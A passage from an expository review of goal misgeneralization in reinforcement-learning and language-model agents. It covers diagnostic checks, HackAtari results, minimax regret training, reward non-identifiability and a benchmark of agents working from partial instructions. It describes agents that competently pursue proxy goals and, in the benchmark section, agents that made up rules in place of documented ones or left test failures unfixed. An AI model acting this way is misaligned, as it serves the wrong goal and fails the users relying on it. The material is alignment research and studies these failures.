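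An agent can keep relying on a proxy even when its training includes cases where the proxy fails. In another maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a small region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze at random, but it stopped using location as a proxy only when the region was quite large.

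### Four checks

Different studies have used different parts of a diagnosis that works best as a whole:

1. Compare the agent with random play in the new setting.
2. Score the agent on several possible goals as well as the intended one.
3. Move the rewarded object and change nothing else.
4. Retrain the agent briefly in the new setting on the intended reward, and compare it with an agent that starts from scratch there.

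An agent that scores clearly better than random play has kept some competence. One that scores about the same may have lost its competence, or it may be skillfully pursuing a goal that earns no reward. A score far below random play suggests a competent agent with a harmful goal, like the one that followed a misleading bot from one wrong sphere to the next. But an agent that hardly moves can also score below random play in a game where random moves sometimes earn points, so it helps to use the best single action as a second baseline. The Freeway agent, for example, scored 0.2 in heavy traffic, where pressing one button throughout scored 5.0.

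For the second check, the evaluator needs a common scale. For a candidate goal g, one choice is

$$z_g = \frac{S_g(\text{agent}) - S_g(\text{random})}{S_g(\text{best}) - S_g(\text{random})}$$

where S_g is the score on goal g and "best" is an agent trained for that goal. Suppose that in 100 levels with a moved coin, random play collects 20 coins and reaches the end 5 times, while a specialist manages 98 of either. An agent that collects 45 coins and reaches the end 93 times scores 0.32 on the coin and 0.95 on the end. An agent that collects 18 coins and reaches the end 4 times scores about zero on both. The first agent is competent and the second isn't, although both would look bad on a chart of coins collected. The first agent's 0.32 doesn't prove that it is partly seeking coins, because an agent running past the coin collects more by accident than one that wanders. The invisible coin is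 a better baseline for that question.

Shah and colleagues used this kind of comparison in a small grid world where apples give a reward of 1 and colliding with a monster gives a reward of -1. A shield destroys the monster that hits its carrier but gives no reward. They trained one agent in 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always around and shields are worth collecting. In 200-step test episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters early on. The agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the agent trained on 200 steps picked up shields about as often as a random agent, so that rate is a baseline for indifference to shields. The behavior of the agent trained on short episodes fell between pursuing the intended goal and purely preferring shields, so a single label for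 an agent's goal can hide how far it departs from the intended one.

With enough candidate goals, one will always fit the agent's behavior. For example, a stuck agent's behavior fits the goal of staying where it is. Shah and colleagues therefore ask for a non-trivial task on which the model is close to optimal. A further safeguard is to choose the candidate goals on one set of levels and score them on another.

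The third check moves only the rewarded object and keeps the walls, enemies and starting position the same. If the agent follows the object, its goal has carried over to the new layout. If it goes competently to the old place, it was pursuing that place or something near it. If it can no longer act competently, the change in the image was enough to disrupt its skills, and its goal remains unknown. Moving the object can't show which feature near the old place the agent was pursuing, which is why the CoinRun experiment also needed the permeable wall. The check also doesn't work for games like Pong, where no object marks the reward.

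The fourth check is Shah and colleagues' test of capability, which asks whether an agent can be tuned quickly to do the task. If an agent needs 2 million steps to learn to fetch moved coins and a new agent needs 40 million, the first agent already had most of the necessary skill. Quick relearning doesn't prove that the original failure was one of goals, because a stuck agent may also recover quickly. Slow relearning doesn't settle the question either. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent relearned slowly, but it played well once the images it received were translated to resemble those from its training.

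The second and fourth checks therefore need to be read together. An agent that scores near zero on every sensible candidate goal has a capability failure, no matter how fast it relearns. An agent that scores highly on another goal and quickly learns the intended task has misgeneralized its goal. If it scores highly on another goal but is slow to learn the intended one, it still counts as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' published definition, but as a capability failure under Shah and colleagues'.

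### Amidar, Breakout and HackAtari again

The Amidar agent's collapse on boards with filled segments or new starting places was a capability failure. Witty and colleagues looked at its moves and saw that it mostly stood still. It was also bad at avoiding enemies, since its episodes ended early. Agents trained on such boards did well, so the boards were playable. Witty and colleagues did not briefly retrain the original agent on them, so we don't know how much of its skill was recoverable, but it was a capability failure either way. On boards with fewer enemies, even agents trained on them did badly, so a low score there can't be attributed to either failure.

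Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent also had a capability failure. It failed when shapes were added to the screen and recovered when the images were translated to look like the original game, so it still had the skill to hit the ball but couldn't use it on the altered screen. The published scores don't record where the paddle went, so the agent may have been chasing the added shapes, but that seems unlikely because green lines and diagonals hurt its performance as much as a rectangle did.

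HackAtari, the collection of altered Atari games, supplies a finer comparison. Blüml and colleagues tested trained agents on the altered games without any retraining. These are the scores of two of them, averaged over the middle half of the runs:

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, all bricks red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
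| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Pong, opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |

In Breakout, changing the brick colors didn't hurt the PPO agent's performance, but changing the color of the paddle and ball ruined it. This looks like a capability failure, because it is hard to name a goal that a red ball would lead the agent to pursue. The variation recolors both objects at once, so we can't tell from the scores which one the agent failed to recognize.

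The Pong result could be either kind of failure. A game of Pong ends at 21 points, so a score of −15 means that the PPO agent lost by about 21 to 6. If it had learned to keep its paddle level with the opponent's and still did so precisely, it would be pursuing a wrong goal by the definition of Langosco and colleagues, because "match the opponent's height" would explain its behavior well. If it moved erratically when the opponent stopped, it had lost its competence. Scores can't distinguish these cases, but a record of both paddles' heights would. IMPALA's score barely changed, so that agent may not have depended on the opponent's paddle.

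Kangaroo is harder still to diagnose. The player is a mother kangaroo who earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. Blüml and colleagues mention that agents prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the joey. An agent with that preference has nothing to do once the monkeys are removed, but an agent that never learned to climb to the joey would also score zero, so removing the monkeys makes the two failures impossible to tell apart. It would be better to leave harmless monkeys in a corner, see whether the agent goes to them, and then retrain it briefly on the climb. A third possibility is that the agent is following its reward faithfully, since punching monkeys earns points, in which case the mistake lies in the reward.

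Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence of misaligned policies that choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The evidence that agents rely on shortcuts is strong, especially in Pong. But an agent can rely on a shortcut without having a wrong goal, and it may simply stop playing competently when the shortcut disappears. Their measure of performance change includes the first check, because it subtracts the score of random play in both versions of a game. The second and fourth checks are missing. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the collection, reports training PPO agents on altered games, which confirms that such games are learnable. It doesn't measure how quickly an agent trained on the original game would adapt.

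### Why researchers found wrong goals later

Researchers can see that an agent's goal is wrong only if the agent remains competent in new environments. The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels failed about a third of new ones. Moving the coin would have mixed the two failures together, because an agent that falls into the first chasm fails wherever the coin is. By the time Langosco and colleagues moved it, Procgen had made it routine to train on 100,000 generated levels, and their agents could finish levels they had never seen. The diagnosis of wrong goals in 2021 thus depended on progress against the failures that Witty, Cobbe and others had measured in 2018 and 2019.

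The same order can appear within a single training run. Shah and colleagues trained an agent without resets in a world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping increased its reward, so the reward did not distinguish fast chopping from sustainable chopping. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees in most copies of the world and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave trees standing when few remained. In a version where a cleared forest never grows back, it could not recover.

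A capability failure can therefore hide a wrong goal. When its view was flipped upside down, the sphere-visiting agent got stuck, which hid the fact that it had learned to follow other players. A designer who fixed its vision and stopped testing would have released an agent that follows anyone. Designers need to check an agent's goal again after every improvement in its competence.

### Variety of the right kind

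More levels, random starting places and varied physics all improve competence, as the earlier experiments on CoinRun, Amidar and simulated robots show. The agents that ran past the coin had trained on 100,000 arrangements of platforms and enemies, and the coin was at the end of every one. Another million such levels would have made them better at reaching the end, but correcting their goal requires some levels where pursuing the proxy and earning the reward take different actions.

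The 2 percent of CoinRun levels with moved coins had little effect on the average return. A coin is worth 10 points, so if an agent that ignores it misses 60 percent of the moved coins, it loses an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 10, or 0.12 points, per level. That incentive is small, but once the agent has mastered the obstacles, collecting those coins is one of the few ways left to improve. If only 0.1 percent of levels had moved coins, the incentive would be 0.006 points, and the agent might never learn to collect them.

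In the monster world, longer episodes fixed the problem. Shah and colleagues trained another agent on 100-step episodes, long enough for it to encounter situations with no monsters left, and it behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes. The extra steps worked because they included moments when collecting shields competed with collecting apples. If the monsters had come back every few steps, longer episodes would have reinforced the same confusion.

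Wider exploration has the same limit. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that an agent should learn to act well in as much of the reachable state space as possible, even when the test involves states it can't reach in training. In its example, the background color happens to match the right action in the states on the agent's best path. If the agent also practices in other states where the right action is to go down, it sees several backgrounds paired with that action and is more likely to learn that color is irrelevant. This breaks accidental correlations that hold only along the usual path, but not those that hold in every reachable state. In the original CoinRun levels, for example, the coin is always at the end, however widely the agent explores.

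Making an agent more competent can make its behavior worse if its goal is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts which state each action leads to, and a reward model predicts how much reward that state gives. A better transition model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is biased, a better transition model makes the agent plan more competently toward the wrong outcome.

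Suppose a room holds a prize worth 1 and a trap worth −1, and the agent reaches whatever it aims for with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. With an accurate reward model, raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the average return from 0.3 to 0.9. If the reward model wrongly assigns the prize's value to the trap and the trap's value to the prize, the same improvement lowers the return from −0.3 to −0.9. A designer who sees a return of −0.3, guesses that poor planning is the cause and improves the agent's planning would therefore make the return worse.

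### Minimax regret training

Langosco and colleagues could fix the CoinRun agent because they knew the coin's position was the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a way of finding the informative levels without that knowledge. It calls a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the true goal. In the other levels, any agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also does perfectly on the true goal, so training in them never discourages the proxy.

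Ordinary training maximizes the average return. If returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. If α is 1 percent, any training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may stop at this agent. If every level is distinguishing after release, and the agent loses more than 0.8 in each, its average loss rises above 0.8. The researchers prove the general version of this argument, which shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but which policy training finds depends on the network and the algorithm.

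Their alternative relies on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains to make even that regret small:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here Λ is a distribution over levels. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the agent changes. Because the policy observes the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε under any later distribution over the same levels, since the adversary could have chosen that distribution. If the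 agent sees only part of the level, this bound rises by the regret that no policy could avoid.

Regret is a better objective for the adversary than minimizing the agent's return, the more obvious choice, because a return-minimizing adversary favors levels that nobody can solve. When the researchers tried one in a maze with cheese, about 80 percent of the levels it stored were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18 percent of freshly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents failed even on ordinary levels, so a remedy intended for wrong goals had produced a capability failure. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so a regret-seeking adversary would have no incentive to select it.

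The main experiments used three small maze worlds. In the first, the cheese usually lies in the top left corner. In the second, it usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. In the third, the agent collects keys to open chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and the numbers reversed in the test. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent and compared three training methods:

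- **Domain randomization** draws levels from the fixed training mixture.
- **Robust prioritized level replay** keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains only on levels from the store.
- **ACCEL** also makes new levels by applying 12 small edits to stored ones, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting place. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

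Estimating regret requires knowing the best possible return. One estimate used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. The other computed the best possible return exactly with a search algorithm, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

Domain randomization needed about 10 percent of levels to be distinguishing ones to learn the right goal in the corner and key worlds, and about 1 percent in the dish world. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 percent, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact regret learned the right goal in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The regret-based methods took about twice as long because they play extra episodes to estimate regret.

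The researchers also checked that these were goal failures. Each agent earned a high return on ordinary levels, and in the distinguishing levels its proxy score rose where its true return fell. The key world had no simple proxy reward, so they counted the keys in the agent's inventory. At most three chests were within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was collecting too many. Scoring the agents on both the proxy and the true goal is the second of the four checks, and the results suggest that the agents still had enough skill to pursue the proxy.

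### Where regret training falls short

In the key world, ACCEL with the estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so its best return so far may be far below the best possible. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a level, but usually opens one and has never opened more. The estimated regret is 0, while the true regret is 2 if we ignore discounting. In an ordinary level where the agent averages two chests and has once opened three, the estimate is 1. The adversary then selects the ordinary level and discards the one that would have corrected the agent's goal.

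Regret training can only amplify the levels it finds. When distinguishing levels were very rare, the less advanced methods also failed. In a further experiment, edits could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests, and ACCEL learned the right goals even when the original training mixture contained no distinguishing levels. But a person still had to decide that edits could move the cheese. Some agents also had blind spots, particular positions where they still failed to fetch the cheese.

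The thresholds of 1 and 10 percent are specific to these worlds. In the dish world, the agent's input represented the dish in six channels and the cheese in one, which made the proxy easier to learn. When the dish had only one channel, even domain randomization became fairly robust at small shares. Longer training helped a little. At a share of 0.1 percent, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, but at lower shares it didn't match most regret-based methods even after 1,500 million steps.

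The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels where it matters most, and that the designer can train there. Either assumption can fail, since designers are most likely to overlook rare situations. If no available level separates the proxy from the true goal, regret training cannot teach the agent the difference. For that case, the researchers point to work in which the agent detects unfamiliar situations and asks an expert for the right action, incurring a penalty for asking. Another approach describes the task to the agent in words, to make the intended goal easier to learn than the proxy.

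## Cases that fit neither label cleanly

Classifying a failure as one of goals or of competence assumes that an observer can tell the two apart. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone is never enough to do so, because a bad planner with one goal can act exactly like a good planner with another. The paper is about machines that infer what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent whose competence is in doubt, including a trained one.

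### A bad planner and a good one can act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and the planner p, which includes the agent's mistakes and biases, turns that reward function into a policy. The pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can output π whatever the reward is.

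Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a coin at the left end, and it walks right. At least three accounts fit:

| What the agent wants | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The right-hand end | Well | Walks right |
| The coin | Backward, always choosing the worst action for its goal | Walks right |
| Nothing | It walks right whatever the reward | Walks right |

If the agent also walks right in a second corridor, where the coin is at the right end, the observer can rule out the backward planner, which would have gone left. But the agent could still want the coin and always assume that it is at the right end, which would explain its behavior in both corridors. Testing more corridors can't rule out every explanation of this kind, because the proof applies to the whole policy, including its response to every corridor the observer could build.

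Other ambiguities about rewards are milder. Doubling every reward leaves the best behavior unchanged, so the scale doesn't matter. Two different rewards may produce the same best behavior in one environment, but an observer who knows that the agent plays optimally can usually tell them apart in another. If the agent may be making mistakes, extra environments are not enough to identify the reward. An assistant that doesn't know the true reward then can't guarantee low regret, because for any policy it follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.

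Preferring the simplest account of an agent's behavior does not reliably identify what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and reward. That program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for the policy π, since running the planner on the reward produces π. Several absurd pairs come close to this minimum, such as an agent that wants nothing and follows π regardless, or one that gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does. A faithful account of a person would need a longer program because it would have to list each bias and its strength. Simplicity also can't rule out an account's mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans as badly as possible, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program.

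The result has weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and the claim that a faithful account is longer is a conjecture with informal support. A designer also knows more about a trained agent than an observer knows about a stranger, including the reward used to train it. Still, people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody can learn these from observation alone.

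### What retraining and prompting add

A reader raised the same objection in the comments on *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik's note on separating capabilities from alignment. The reader asked why two axes are better than one if a policy has no unique split into a planner and a reward. Another commenter replied that the proof rules out only a split made without extra assumptions, and that people often have extra information, for instance from fine-tuning or prompting experiments.

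The reply is good because the proof concerns a fixed policy. Retraining changes the policy, and the speed of the change is new evidence, though this assumes that an agent that learns a skill quickly already had it. A skeptic could treat the network and its training algorithm as one larger policy and apply the proof again. Retraining therefore doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, but it replaces a guess about the agent's goals with a weaker assumption about learning, which most people who run such experiments accept.

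Sometimes the designer has written the goal down, so nobody has to infer it. One example is a robot that plans by searching for the movements that earn the most reward. In a new setting, the search often fails to find good movements. Suppose a robot arm has to reach a cup behind a pane of glass, and its search looks only at small changes to the current movement. The arm presses against the glass and stays there. An observer who assumed perfect planning would infer that the robot wants to touch the glass, but the reward function in its code rewards only reaching the cup, so "capability failure" is the natural name for this.

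A mistaken guess about an agent's goal can be harmless. One proposal measures an agent's competence by training a fresh agent on the inferred reward. For an agent stuck against a wall, the inferred reward would be for staying at the wall. The stuck agent doesn't actually have that goal, but a fresh agent would master it almost at once, so the measure would correctly assign the stuck agent very little competence.

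### Priors, computation and systems of several agents

The agents-and-devices test used by Langosco and colleagues expresses its assumptions as prior probabilities, and its result can depend on which possible goals are listed. A short list made the agent pushing against the top wall look much more goal-directed than a long one did. The opposite error can occur when the list omits a competent agent's actual goal. No listed goal then explains the agent's path well, so it may look like a device.

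A longer list of candidate goals makes the calculation harder. In a game that the agent sees as pixels, a goal could be almost any function of the screen. Training a separate agent for each of 1,000 candidate goals, at the 200 million steps the CoinRun agents needed, would take 200 billion steps.

The test can also give the wrong result for systems of several agents. Suppose two robots push a box from opposite sides with equal force, each trying to move it to a different end of the room. The box stays put, so the system looks like a stuck agent, even though each robot is doing its job competently.

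Failures of image classifiers are also hard to label. In reinforcement learning, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward function. A classifier doesn't move through an environment, so when it mislabels a panda after a tiny change to the picture, there is no sequence of actions that an observer could compare with a goal. Commenters on Mikulik's note disagreed about this case. One called it a pure capability failure, and another asked why it didn't count as having the wrong objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

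### An agent that may not see the coin

The best-known example of a wrong goal is similarly ambiguous. In their introduction, Langosco and colleagues suggest that a CoinRun agent "might not recognize the coin" in an unfamiliar place, in which case the failure would begin with perception. Alternatively, the agent recognizes the coin and runs past it. The agent takes the same path either way, and both cases meet their definition of goal misgeneralization because the agent competently reaches the end of the level but earns little reward.

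The published evidence leans toward indifference but isn't conclusive. The critic's value estimates hardly depended on whether a coin was in view, and maps of the pixels that most influenced those estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. This pattern could arise because the critic's network never learned to tell the coin from the wall beside it, or because it did but the coin added no predictive information beyond what the wall provided.

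An evaluator could test perception separately by freezing the network and fitting a simple formula that computes the coin's position from its internal features, as Mesbah and Wu did with an agent's own position. If no formula works on levels with moved coins, the network has probably lost the information. If one works, the information is there and the policy doesn't use it. Better vision might help an agent that has lost the information, but an agent that doesn't use it would still run past the coin.

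In Langosco and colleagues' version of the game of keys and chests, both kinds of failure could appear in a single episode. Only opening chests earned reward, and chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When tests reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally, it then spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. The agent had learned the wrong goal, collecting keys for their own sake, and it also treated the inventory display as part of the maze. The wrong goal would not be apparent from the end of the episode alone, when the agent was stuck in a corner.

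### Planners that aim at unreachable states

Some agents choose such impossible targets in normal operation. A learned model, the generator, produces possible future states, and the agent picks one to aim for. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the generator produces a state that the agent can't reach.

Their main test is a grid game in which the agent must find a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster, while avoiding lava. The agent can't put down an item once it has picked it up. The generator may produce a state that can't exist, such as a board without an agent. It may also produce a possible state that the agent can no longer reach, such as standing beside the shield without the sword when the agent already has the sword.

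Such a target attracts the agent because the plan looks short. Leaving out any reward along the way, the agent values a target at

$$\gamma^{D} \, V$$

where D is the estimated number of steps to the target and V is the return the agent expects from there. With γ = 0.9, a real target six steps away with V = 1 is worth 0.53. An unreachable target that also has V = 1, but which the agent wrongly believes to be two steps away, is worth 0.81, so the agent chooses it. With the correct distance, which is infinite, its value would be 0.

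Agents often get these distances wrong because they usually learn them only from states they have reached. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a separate network, the evaluator, which estimates the distance to each proposed target. After every move, it adjusts its estimate toward one plus the estimate from the next state. The estimate is zero once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends somewhere else. It settles at the true distance for a reachable target but climbs toward the top of its range for an unreachable one, because nothing brings it down. Half of the evaluator's training pairs come from within one episode, a quarter use states from other episodes of the same task, and the last quarter use the generator's proposals, including the impossible ones.

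They attached the evaluator to an existing planning agent, Skipper, and trained it on 50 layouts of the game. About 3 percent of the generator's proposed targets were impossible states, and about 5 percent were states the agent could no longer reach. With the evaluator, the agent chose such targets much less often and did better on new layouts, both those with more lava than in training and those with less.

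Another agent, LEAP, is more fragile because it plans a whole chain of targets, and one unreachable target ruins the plan. If 8 percent of proposals were unreachable and LEAP picked them at random, a chain of five would contain at least one unreachable target 34 percent of the time. Zhao (2025) reports in his thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, that LEAP failed so often on 12-by-12 grids that he had to compare its versions on 8-by-8 grids, where the evaluator also helped.

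Zhao argues that errors about what is reachable contribute to both capability and goal failures. Judging whether a target is reachable requires an agent to understand its own abilities, so a misjudgment is a capability failure. It also makes bad targets look attractive, so the agent competently heads for the wrong place. The planner that Ngo and colleagues describe separates the two more neatly, with capability errors in its model of how the world changes and goal errors in its model of reward. But in the sword game, an agent with a correct model of reward can still head for the wrong destination because it is mistaken about movement. Wrongly rejecting a reachable target can also do harm, because the agent may turn to a riskier one.

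These experiments used small grids, where the researchers could calculate every true distance. Nobody can do that for most real tasks, which makes it harder to know how often an agent's plans depend on impossible states.

### Bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* avoids naming an agent's goal altogether. It runs the same model on the same task many times and uses the split of error into squared bias and variance to ask how much of the error is consistent. Its main measure is the share that comes from variance:

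$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

where i runs over the questions in a test. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means that its mistakes cancel out on average.

The paper computes this in several ways for multiple-choice questions. In the easiest to follow, each answer is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Squared bias is the squared distance from the model's average answer to the right one, and variance is the average squared distance from each answer to that average. For a question with four options, where A is right, the results are:

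| The model's answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Each option equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best of these models has the highest incoherence. If a model's only mistake on a question is to answer B with probability q, its incoherence on that question is 1 − q, which rises as the model makes the mistake less often.

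The researchers tested three commercial models released in 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs checked by unit tests, and questions about safety-related behavior, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This wasn't only because harder questions take longer. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, errors in the longer half were much less consistent, although accuracy was about the same.

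On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but did not change bias. An agent acting in the world can rarely average attempts this way because it can't undo its earlier actions. The researchers conclude that advanced systems doing complex tasks are likely to fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal.

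Consistent failure is weak evidence that an agent has a stable goal, though inconsistent failure is some evidence against one. On the five-by-five grid, the agent that starts in the second column always ends up against the top wall, three cells from the goal. Its squared error is 9 on every run, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that walks competently to the top left corner every time has a squared error of 16, and its incoherence is also 0. If the stuck agent broke ties at random, it would wander and its variance would rise, even though it had learned the same table.

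The measure can also give a competent agent a high incoherence score. Suppose an agent should stop at position 0, but fetches an object from position −3 on half of its runs and from position 3 on the other half. Its average position is correct, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1, even though it carried out every trip skillfully.

A version of the stuck agent appeared in the paper's synthetic experiment, where networks learned to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. Beyond a certain point, the smaller networks could no longer follow the path and stalled, which reduced their variance and made them look more coherent.

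The researchers also split bias into how far the model departs, on average, from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. Neither part distinguishes a model that lacks skill from one that has the wrong aim. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may not know the chemistry.

### Language-model agents that collapse

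To judge what an agent is aiming at, an evaluator first needs to know whether it can do the task. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) presents a test that makes this check possible. Each of its 64 software and research tasks has five requirements, and the user's first instruction covers at most two of them. In one example, a user whose shop checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most timed-out payments went through, so an agent that does only what the user asked will charge customers twice. The same tasks also come with complete instructions, as a control for whether the agent can do them.

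The eight strongest models met all five requirements in 61 to 83 percent of tasks with complete instructions. With partial ones, their success rate on the first submission fell by 53 to 67 points. Some of the weaker models barely lost anything, as the average share of requirements met on the first submission shows:

| Model | Complete instructions | Partial instructions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
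| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.8 | 48.8 | 40.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.2 | 68.8 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 41.9 | 9.1 | 32.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 9.7 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Qwen3.5-9B could hardly do the tasks under either condition, so its drop, the smallest in the table, doesn't show that it is good at working out what users need. Similarly, a game agent that acts at random has a generalization gap of about zero.

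Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed episodes with partial instructions and assigned each a main cause. In 24 of them, the agent's behavior collapsed, typically because it repeated an identical command in a loop or reread files until it ran out of context. Small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families collapsed in 14 of their 18 sampled episodes. Their near-zero scores therefore reflect a lack of ability and are little evidence of whether they would have served the user's real needs. The stronger models also collapsed in about 12 percent of their failed episodes, in some cases by resubmitting identical work.

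Most of the other failures are harder to classify. In 72 episodes, the agent mishandled evidence about what the task required. In 25, it made up a rule in place of one the project documented, and in 21, a test run showed the violation but the agent didn't fix it in any of four submissions. It may not have understood the output, or it may have been trying to do only what the user had asked.

The results of prompting, which Mikulik's commenter recommended as extra evidence, are mixed. The stronger models scored 16 to 34 points higher on the first submission when their prompt told them to treat the instruction as evidence than when it told them to treat it as complete. That part of the failure looks like a problem with what the models were aiming for, since a few sentences changed it. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure that remained to a missing ability to infer requirements.

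The models could usually do the work once they knew the rule. Of the requirements behind user complaints, 40 percent remained unmet through the two submissions after the complaint, yet the same model met 84 percent of these when it had complete instructions. This suggests the models were capable all along by the test Shah and colleagues propose, in which a new prompt can reveal a capability. But the complete instructions also spell out the rules the agent was supposed to discover, so an agent that programs well can succeed with them even if it is bad at working out what the user needs.
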